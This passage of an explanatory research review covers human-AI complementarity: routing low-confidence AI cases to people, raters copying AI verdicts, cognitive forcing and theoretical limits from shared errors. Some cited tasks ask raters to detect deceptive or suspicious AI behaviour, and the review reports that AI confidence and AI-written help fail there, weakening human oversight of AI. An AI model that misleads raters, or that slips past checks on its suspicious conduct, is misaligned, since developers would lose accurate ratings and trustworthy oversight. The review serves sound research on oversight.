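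A second AI cannot fully replace the person, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and unassisted people on the same questions. The correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's and a model's. An oracle that picked the right answer whenever either source gave it would be right 74.9% of the time with the two models, and 78.1% or 79.1% with people and one of the models. On seven of the eight sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. If raters copy the AI's errors, this advantage disappears, and developers may mistake the raters' agreement for independent confirmation.

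Jain helped lead all three studies in this section and has since left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on combining human and AI judgement. The studies are therefore not independent of each other, but their results are mostly disappointing, so enthusiasm for the idea is unlikely to explain them. One reader of the nonprofit's announcement objected that better ratings would also help developers build more capable models, so the work might not benefit safety in particular.

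### Showing raters the evidence but not the verdict

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for users and asked people recruited online whether each was accurate. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

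The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, which met the strict standard for complementarity.

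The researchers then tested whether AI help made raters more accurate on those 280 sentences. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The researchers do not report the 45%, but it follows from their other figures.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
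|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict repeated many of its errors. When the AI was wrong, they gave about a quarter fewer right answers than unassisted raters, which nearly cancelled out their gains when it was right. Raters who saw only the search results and the quotes did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had to draw their own conclusions, and the pages the AI had found could be useful even if it had misjudged them.

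Raters given less selective help, either search results without the chosen quotes or AI arguments for both verdicts, did about as well as those given no help. Raters who saw arguments for both verdicts may have ignored them because there was twice as much text to read.

The evidence that showing the verdict does harm is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. Chance would very rarely produce such a large drop in accuracy on the AI's errors. The six-point gain from quotes was statistically significant, but it was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons, and most of the other kinds of help did not do significantly worse than quotes.

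The benefit of quotes also disappeared as raters gained experience. When the researchers collected more ratings with quotes and took a majority vote, routing reached 91.3%, two points higher than with unassisted raters. But they had opened this round to people who had practised in earlier ones. In a later round, unassisted raters reached 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and quotes no longer helped significantly. Routing then scored 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with quotes. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, scored 70.0%, worse than those with no help.

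The gain from routing is more reliable than the gain from quotes, since it appeared again with new ratings. It may still be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

### Combining answers on a wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach beyond fact-checking. Its 1,886 items included science questions, puzzles, factual lookups, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which raters had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times. More than 420 people recruited online answered the items without seeing the model's answers. The researchers dropped 300 items that were too easy for the AI and used 40% of the rest to set their routing rules, which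 left 952 for the test.

| Who decides | Accuracy on the 952 test items |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |
| Oracle | 77.8% |

Routing therefore gained 0.4 points, or about four items, out of a possible 8.9 points. The study was too small to tell whether that gain was real, and the true gain could also be somewhat larger. Xu and colleagues had planned for at least 1,500 items, based on the 1.6-point gain in the fact-checking study, but they tested fewer items and found a smaller gain. They estimate the study's statistical power at 5.4%, meaning that if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study like this would detect it only about one time in 20, roughly as often as it would find a difference if none existed.

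Xu and colleagues next tried helping people on the items where the AI was least confident. GPT-5-mini, which could search the web, gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Forty-six raters saw these answers before giving their own. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 122 test items.

| GPT-5-mini's own answer | Items | No help | Two candidate answers | Change |
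|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (could be chance) |

Overall, AI help raised raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's own 37.7%. Raters improved much more when the AI was right, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. But raters did no worse with help on the items the AI got wrong, so on average they were not repeating the AI's errors. The difference between the gains on items the AI got right and those it got wrong could also be due to chance.

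The average hides some copying. When the AI's own answer was wrong, raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. On 15 of the 191 items with assisted answers, most unassisted raters were right, but most assisted raters were wrong after seeing two wrong candidate answers. Several of these items were tedious, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, and raters may have accepted a suggestion to avoid the work.

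Splitting items into subtasks had more uneven results. GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine subtasks and asked people to answer the roughly one in five on which its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on questions that required looking up several facts, since people could search for each fact separately. Accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on expert science questions. Each figure comes from 20 or fewer items.

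The method failed on all 17 transcripts that raters had to check for suspicious behaviour. The AI wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation and almost never included one about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. When that question was missing, raters could not correct an error on it.

### Three candidate answers or a list of subtasks

Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of both kinds of help on 3,957 items in eight sets. The items included factual and cultural questions, reasoning puzzles, choices between two chatbot replies, and judgements about whether an AI had been deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. Each item got three judgements without help and three with each kind of help, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer.

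People without help scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. An oracle that picked the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%, so people and Sonnet were often wrong on different items. However, the researchers chose tasks on which AI models often fail, and their most common reason for rejecting a task was that models were already too good at it. The large gap between Sonnet and the oracle does not show how much people could add to AI ratings in general.

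For the first kind of help, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers, each with a reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from defaulting to its top answer.

For the second, Gemini split the item into subtasks, explained how each related to the question and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and had to supply the missing ones. Gemini then either divided the unresolved subtasks further or wrote a final answer for the rater to review.

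| Result, without help → with help | Three candidates from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy on items that model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Accuracy on items that model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Oracle choosing between people and that model | 78.0% → about 72% | 76.6% → about 71% |

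With Gemini's subtasks, people were two points more accurate overall than without help, but an oracle choosing between their answers and Gemini's would have been about five points less accurate. A developer who looked only at raters' accuracy would conclude that the help worked, although the raters had become less useful for correcting the AI. Some of the lost corrections mattered for safety. People correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for a household robot without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

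When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but the right answer was also listed, raters rarely chose the right one. Among raters who picked a listed answer in these cases, only 11% chose correctly on one set of deception items and 16% on the choices between chatbot replies, which is worse than picking at random. Raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not simply deferring to it. One likely reason is that Sonnet wrote the arguments for every candidate and argued more convincingly for its top choice. On one deception item, for example, it presented the right answer as something "one could argue". Some of these items may also mislead people and models in the same way.

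The subtasks were meant to direct people to the parts that Gemini found difficult, but people mostly reviewed its work instead. On cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers. In one choice between two chatbot replies, all three unassisted raters picked the reply preferred by the person in the original conversation. With help, raters saw a series of questions that Gemini had already answered in favour of the other reply, and all three picked that reply.

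Subtasks could also lead raters to make errors that Gemini did not. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was 24 years after a certain musician's and 60 years after a certain producer's. Gemini had the right answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the method showed raters only the subtasks. The three raters started from different facts that Gemini had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director.

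### Why routing by confidence recovered so little

Sending the AI's least confident cases to people works only if people do better than the AI on those cases. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people usually did not. The table sorts the 952 test items by who was right and shows GPT-5-mini's average confidence after calibration.

| Who was right | Items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
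| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident about items that people also got wrong. It was fairly confident about many of the 85 items that only people got right, so the routing rule sent just nine of the 85 to people. Even the best possible confidence cutoff, chosen using the correct answers, would have raised accuracy only to 69.5%.

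GPT-5-mini's confidence was least useful where people could add the most. Items about deceptive or suspicious behaviour made up 19% of the test but a third of the items that only people got right. On items about such behaviour, the model's confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance, so calibration could not help.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, with small and large sets of items weighted equally. Across all test items, the best rule for pairing Sonnet with unassisted people raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 68.0%, a significant gain but far short of the oracle's 79.1%.

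The models' stated confidence was moderately informative, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. The level of agreement among the three people was less informative, at 0.64. A rule that compares agreement within each group also missed some errors. On unsafe tasks for the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people got right. Because the rule settled ties in the AI's favour, it chose Sonnet's answer even when people were unanimous. Another rule learned to choose Gemini every time, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

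Whether people or an uncertain AI are more likely to be right can also depend on the task. On cultural questions where Sonnet's five answers were divided and it disagreed with people, people were right on 33 and Sonnet on 17. On such reasoning puzzles, people were right on 11 and Sonnet on 17.

Routing by subject did no better. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation and at answering simple factual questions they could look up, while GPT-5-mini was better at technical checks and chains of facts. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for a model that assigned each item to a person or the AI. The resulting answers were on average 1.1 points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

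Routing helped most consistently on factual questions that people can look up. It added 1.6 points in the study by Jain and colleagues and on a similar set of questions in the study by Xu and colleagues. In the latest study, it added about five points to Sonnet's 81.2% on such questions, but nothing to Gemini's 89.2%. Dividing cases between people and GPT-4o also worked for amateur fact-checkers. Someone who finds the right web page may easily answer a factual question that an AI gets wrong, but the puzzles an AI can't solve are often too hard for people as well.

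Combining AI help with routing can be worse than using either alone. Help mainly benefits people on items the AI gets right, but a routing rule already uses the AI's answer on most of those, so most of the benefit disappears. The harm on items the AI gets wrong remains. After routing, Sonnet's candidate answers reduced accuracy on those items by 7.2 points, while Gemini's subtasks reduced it by 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Raters who worked with Gemini's subtasks also reported higher confidence, so the rule used their answers more often.

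### Did the help cause the copying?

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison does not show that the help caused the difference. They collected the three kinds of judgement in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged all the household-robot items without help, while 43 judged them with subtasks.

However, a difference in ability between the groups would not easily explain the results, because more able people should do better whether the AI is right or wrong. People with help did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if the help drew them towards the AI's answers. The pattern also appears in individual answers, so it does not depend on how the researchers combined three people's votes. The fact-checking study provides stronger evidence because it compared kinds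 of help at the same time, using separate groups from one pool of raters. It also found that raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse when the AI was wrong.

The size of the effect is less certain. Shi and colleagues sorted items by whether Sonnet or Gemini got them right when working alone, but the advice raters saw came from separate runs of the same models. Some raters will have seen good advice on an item the model got wrong alone, or bad advice on an item it got right, so the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% does not measure how people respond to wrong advice. Sorting the items by the advice itself would probably have shown a larger contrast between the two groups.

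The assistants were also worse on some tasks than the models they were compared with. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when they answered factual and cultural questions alone, but not when they helped raters. With Sonnet's candidates, people's accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26.3 points. Many of those errors must have come from the assistant's inability to search, so the drop is weak evidence of how raters would use an assistant that could. An assistant with search might do less harm, although the AI in the fact-checking study had search and its verdicts still misled people.

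Each kind of help came from only one model, so the differences between kinds of help could come from either the method or the model. Some of the reference answers are also debatable. When raters chose between chatbot replies, the reply the original user preferred counted as correct, but raters did not see the earlier conversation. On those items, a rater who agreed with the AI against the reference answer was not necessarily wrong.

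The raters in all three studies were not specialists in most of the subjects they judged. Experts might catch more of an AI's errors, especially on difficult science questions. But a misleading verdict could also reduce their accuracy more, as it did for the practised fact-checkers.

### Why the two studies of candidate answers disagree

People who saw candidate answers did much worse on items the AI got wrong in the study by Shi and colleagues, but not in the one by Xu and colleagues. One difference is that Xu and colleagues gave help only on items where the AI was unsure, while Shi and colleagues gave it on all items, including those where the AI was confidently wrong. An unsure AI might write less persuasive explanations, but that cannot fully explain the different results, because in the fact-checking study the AI's reasoning and verdict misled raters even on the 280 sentences it was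 unsure about.

People in the study by Xu and colleagues also had fewer right answers to lose. Without help, individual raters got 19.3% of the items the AI got wrong right, compared with 61.4% in the fact-checking study and 36.7% by group vote in the latest study. If raters had lost a quarter of their right answers, as the fact-checkers did, accuracy would have fallen from 19.3% to about 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so a fall that large is unlikely, and something must have made up for the copying.

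The candidate answers themselves probably did. GPT-5-mini offered two and could search for them, so the list could include the right answer even when the AI's usual answer was wrong. Raters who adopted a suggestion on these items were right 22% of the time. On items this hard, a list that is occasionally right can help people about as often as it misleads them.

The comparison group may also have had AI help. Xu and colleagues let participants use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. If some of the supposedly unassisted people copied a chatbot's errors, the study would understate how much the candidates misled raters. Shi and colleagues do not know what outside help their participants used, so the same problem could affect their results.

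It is still unclear whether showing people evidence without a verdict helps them catch an AI's confident errors. Among the sentences the AI got wrong, Jain and colleagues report how such evidence affected raters only for those where the AI was unsure. Routing by confidence never sends people the AI's confident errors. Shi and colleagues recommend testing evidence without a verdict on these errors, along with asking raters for their own judgement before they see any advice.

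## What the experiments share and why their results differ

In these experiments, fact-checkers gave a calibrated AI too little weight, overriding it even when its confidence was close to 100%. People solving reasoning puzzles made the opposite error and accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers. One person can make both errors on the same task, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and disagrees with someone on a yes-or-no question. If the two judgements rest on independent evidence, the disagreement should divide the person's odds of being right by 9. In the formula used for the radiologists, a person who gives the AI half its proper weight divides those odds by only 3, the square root of 9. Someone who was 80% sure of their answer drops to 57% and keeps it, when they should have dropped to 31% and switched. Someone who was 60% sure drops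 to 33% and switches. So a person who always gives this AI half its proper weight still copies its error whenever they are less than 75% sure of a right answer.

Experiments that measure both under-reliance and over-reliance on AI tend to find both. In one task, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports under-reliance of 41% and over-reliance of 35% in the same group. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that people moved on average about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's, whether or not the move helped. Moving halfway is under-reliance when the AI is right and over-reliance when it is wrong.

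The error a study reports therefore depends partly on what it measures. Researchers mostly see people ignoring good advice when they compare a team with a stronger AI, and mostly see people copying the AI's errors when they plant wrong advice and count how often people accept it.

### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | People | Answered before seeing advice? | What the AI showed | How often the AI was wrong | Feedback on right answers | Main error |
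|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, chest X-rays | Radiologists | In one of three designs | Probability | No single rate (AUC 0.85) | None | Counting shared evidence twice |
| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | Amateurs | No | Probability | 27% | After every statement | Overrating their own evidence |
| Ma and colleagues, incomes | Amateurs | Yes | Answer and confidence | 25% | During training, for about half | Keeping wrong answers they felt sure of |
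| Fernandes and colleagues, logic problems | Amateurs | No | Chatbot replies | 32% | None | Overestimating their scores |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | Amateurs | No | Answer and explanation | About 50% | For about half, in one experiment | Copying |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Radiologists | No | Suggested rating | 30% | None reported | Copying |
| Vicente and Matute, tissue images | Students and online participants | No | Label | 17% | During practice only | Copying, which continued without the AI |
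| Jain and colleagues, AI-written sentences | Online raters | No | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 40% of the sentences it was unsure about | None reported | Copying |

In all of these experiments, people had no reliable way to tell whether they or the AI was right in a given case. It is harder to explain why the results differ, because the experiments differ in several ways at once.

Researchers tested a few of the contrasts within individual experiments. Shaw and Nave randomly made the chatbot right or wrong, so its wrong answers clearly caused the drop in accuracy. They also varied feedback, but only together with pay. Jain and colleagues compared raters who saw a verdict with raters who saw only evidence, and found that the verdict caused the harm. Marcoccia and colleagues varied pay, which reduced copying, but most of it remained. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different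 amounts of experience, although they could not assign experience at random.

The other contrasts come only from comparing separate studies. For example, two experiments outside the table count against its apparent pattern, that people underuse probabilities and copy verdicts. People shown a verdict by Kovach and colleagues kept their first answer 79% of the time, and nurses shown a percentage by Morey, Rayo and Woods were badly misled by it. The AI's error rate doesn't explain the different results either, since people copied both an AI that was wrong 17% of the time and one that was wrong half the time.

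It may matter more whether people already have an answer of their own. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their first judgement and more readily accepted advice that fitted what they already believed. The fact-checkers could search for evidence and form a view, while a person who opens a chatbot before attempting a puzzle may not have one yet. Only the chest X-ray experiment in the table included both arrangements, and its designs also differed in other ways. The earlier research is mixed too, as the paper also cites clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong disagreement.

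### What 106 experiments found on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the team did better.

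| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks where people create something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

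On average, teams met the weaker standard for complementarity but not the strict one. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, as it comes from only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI, such as filling in the details of a picture. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

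The results differ most by whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was higher than either scored alone.

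People could have scored 69% in the hotel experiment without judging when to trust the AI. Siding with it in a random 78% of disagreements would give the same score. Random deference always gives a score between the person's and the AI's, so it cannot explain the 90% in the bird experiment, where people must have had some idea of which answers to accept. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This fits the results, but they did not test it, and the tasks differ in other ways.

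Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn whether to trust themselves or the AI. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the right answers. Relative to the stronger partner working alone, teams that got feedback did better (*g* = 0.12) than teams that didn't (−0.17), but the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations from the AI (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

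None of those papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the better results in the studies that offered it may have another cause. The fact-checkers stayed overconfident even though they were shown the right answer after every statement. Feedback probably helps most where people can see how the cases the AI gets wrong differ from the others. Berger and colleagues found some support for this in three studies with data on individual trials. People in those studies learned to follow a better AI only if they had informative cues.

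### How accuracy gaps and shared errors limit the gain

Even an ideal method of combining answers can gain little if one partner is much weaker or both make the same mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how these two limits interact. They collected labels and confidence from people and from image classifiers for 4,800 distorted pictures, then compared pairs made up of a person and a classifier, two people, or two classifiers. Their test of complementarity is stricter than the one used elsewhere because a person paired with a classifier must beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers.

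The model gives each partner a score for every possible label. Let *a* be how strongly a partner's scores favour the right label on average, *σ* how noisy they are, and *ρ* the correlation between the two partners' scores once the right label is fixed. If both partners are equally noisy, the strength of the combined evidence for a human-machine pair (HM) and a pair of machines (MM) is

$$r_{HM}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2+a_M^2-2\rho_{HM}\,a_Ha_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}},\qquad r_{MM}=\frac{a_M}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{MM}}}$$

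The pair with the higher *r* is more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people and classifiers, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. People are therefore useful partners for classifiers partly because they fail on different pictures than classifiers do.

The formula shows how good the person has to be. Suppose two AIs have a correlation of 0.7, and a person is somewhat weaker than either. With a human-AI correlation of 0.4, the person adds more than a second AI would if their evidence is at least 79% as strong as the AI's. If the correlation rises to 0.6, they need 94%. At 0.7, even an equally strong person adds no more than the second AI. (A much weaker partner can also help in theory, because a statistician could use their scores to subtract an error they share with the AI, but a person making the final decision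 is unlikely to do this.)

Error mirroring raises this correlation, so people who see the AI's output and repeat its errors need to be more accurate to be worth including, even if their average accuracy has not changed.

### When misuse outweighs new information

Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical model. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, instead let an imperfect person do the combining. They prove that, for squared error and some similar measures,

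$$\text{benefit of AI help}=\text{value of its new information}-\text{penalty for misusing it}$$

The AI's value is how much an ideal reasoner who knew everything the person knows would gain from using it. The penalty is the average distance between that reasoner's decisions and the person's. When the penalty is larger than the value, the person would do better without the AI.

To see when this happens, Amin and colleagues model a person who makes the radiologists' mistake of treating shared evidence as independent, which is called signal dependence neglect. The important quantity is the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

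Suppose someone is estimating a quantity, and their uncertainty before seeing any evidence has a variance of 1. Their own evidence is as informative as their prior knowledge, so it reduces their expected squared error to 0.5. The AI's evidence is half as informative as theirs, so the AI alone has an expected squared error of 0.667. The table applies the model's formulas to two levels of overlap.

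| Overlap | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Person's error with the AI | Person's error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.448 | 0.500 |
| 85% | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

When the AI's information overlaps 85% with the person's, it adds almost nothing new, but the person treats it as independent confirmation and becomes overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. The loss from this overconfidence is about nine times the gain from the AI's new information. The same AI helps when most of its information is new to the person.

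In this model, AI help always reduces the person's error if the overlap is below 50%. Above 50%, it increases the error unless the AI is strong enough. For the person in the example, no AI can produce complementarity once the overlap exceeds 75%. If people don't get better at using AI, a good enough AI does better alone than with the person.

These thresholds are hard to apply because nobody has measured the overlap in the experiments. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant for a given task as AI models improve, unless the AI gains access to new kinds of information. Fact-checking is one such exception, because newer AI models can search the web as people do. Amin and colleagues' model also leaves out overconfidence, which they list as future work.

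### What confidence cannot guarantee

When people combine their answers with the AI's badly, a fixed rule that compares confidence is not a reliable substitute. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that any fixed rule for turning the two partners' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This holds even when both partners are perfectly calibrated.

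An invented example shows how this can happen. A person and an AI each estimate the chance that the answer to a question is "yes".

| AI's probability | Person's probability | Cases | Actually "yes" | Actually "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Both partners are calibrated. When the AI gives "yes" a probability of 80%, for instance, the answer is "yes" in 48 of 60 cases. Each partner is right on 60 of the 80 cases. When they disagree, the partner who gives "yes" 80% is more confident than the one who gives it 40%, because 40% for "yes" is 60% for "no". Following the more confident partner therefore means answering "yes" every time, which is right on 56 cases, while following the less confident one would be right on 64.

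Calibration describes how often each partner is right overall, but not how often each is right when the other disagrees. Measuring the second requires both partners' answers to the same cases, along with the correct answers. Peng and colleagues identify one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated partner who is completely certain. This supports a limited kind of teamwork in which one side decides and the other only corrects obvious mistakes, as in their example of automated line calls in tennis.

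Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a threshold for error correlation above which no confidence-based rule beats the better partner. In 4,000 human-AI pairs from the distorted-picture data, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it gained 0.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

The formula for the threshold is less useful than this comparison because it is accurate only when both partners are close to guessing. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a maximum correlation of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues also claim to explain why only 30% of studies find complementarity. They attribute that figure to Vaccaro and colleagues, but it matches an older review by Hemmer and colleagues. Li and Steyvers report in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity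 in Human-AI Decision-Making* that 16 of the 53 studies in that review found complementarity. The limit also does not apply when people and AIs reach a new answer by discussing a case.

People also often do not know how good an AI is at the task in front of them. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) look for ways of using the AI's predictions that are guaranteed to meet the weaker standard of improving on the person's own. They show that a guarantee is possible if the AI meets some minimum level of usefulness and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of a benefit only if the AI is informative enough, or their own judgement is poor enough, to make up for it.

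People's errors and AI's errors often seem to be positively correlated. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96 for world events and 0.22 for the results of social science experiments. The first figure may exaggerate how alike their reasoning is, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will miss by the same amount whatever happens. Instructing the models to think differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, cautiously combining the two forecasts reduced the error by about 6%.

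### Making people answer first

If people stop judging independently once they see the AI's answer, making them commit to their own answer first might help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways to make people think before accepting advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

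Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to press a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues call the last three designs cognitive forcing. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last column follows from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

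| Design | All meals | AI wrong | AI right (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion at once lowered people's accuracy by 41 points, and forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. But people in the forcing group also seem to have used the AI's correct suggestions less, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Both groups remained far below the AI's 75% accuracy.

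The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The experiment supports making people pause and think, but it does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. On the full task, which included choosing a good substitute, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

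Later evidence on similar remedies is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not substantially improve how they used advice. In film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to the AI did nearly as much harm when people had to request advice as when it appeared automatically, because people usually asked for it.

When people answer before seeing the AI's answer, they leave a record of their independent judgement, which is useful even if answering first doesn't change their final decisions. In the worked example with 100 cases, one person copies the AI on 8 of the 10 cases that only they would have got right. If the system stores their first answers, a second reviewer or a routing rule can still use all 10 right answers.

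Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not correct overconfidence, however. A fact-checker who treats 70% reliable evidence as 90% reliable gives it the same excessive weight whether they answer before or after seeing the advice. Correcting this would require comparing their past confidence with their past accuracy. Kovach and colleagues' participants all answered first, and they still finished about ten points below the AI.

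### Are there too few cases left for people?

A simpler explanation for the failure of human-AI teams is that the AI may be right almost every time a person is. In that case, people have little to contribute, however well they judge their own ability and however independently they think. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of items.

A lack of opportunity can explain a small gain but not a loss, because a team with no opportunity could still match the AI by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did clearly worse than the AI when it was the stronger partner, so people in those experiments must have been overriding its right answers. A lack of opportunity also can't explain why people gave wrong answers to puzzles they would have solved without the chatbot.

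To separate the explanations, researchers need to know how people do without help on the cases the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. The meal experiment provides both. The AI got a quarter of the meals wrong, and people without AI were right on 49% of those, so the opportunity was about 12 points. An oracle would have scored about 87%, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestion at once, so a lack of opportunity was not the problem. About 10 of the missing 31 points were lost because wrong suggestions led people to miss ingredients they would otherwise have found. The other 21 were lost on meals where the AI was right and people still chose the wrong ingredient. Cognitive forcing cut the first loss to about 5 points but raised the second to about 25.

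These figures cannot show that overconfidence caused the second loss, since people may also have distrusted the AI or not paid attention. Showing that it did requires measuring how good their own evidence was, as Agarwal and colleagues did to trace most of the fact-checkers' loss to overconfidence.

The results of Xu and colleagues point to a different obstacle. Their routing rules used answers from people who had not seen the model's answers, so copying the model cannot explain why comparing confidence recovered so little of the available gain.

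How much opportunity remains also varies widely between tasks.

| Task in the study by Xu and colleagues | People, by majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Expert science questions | 44.3% | 68.2% |
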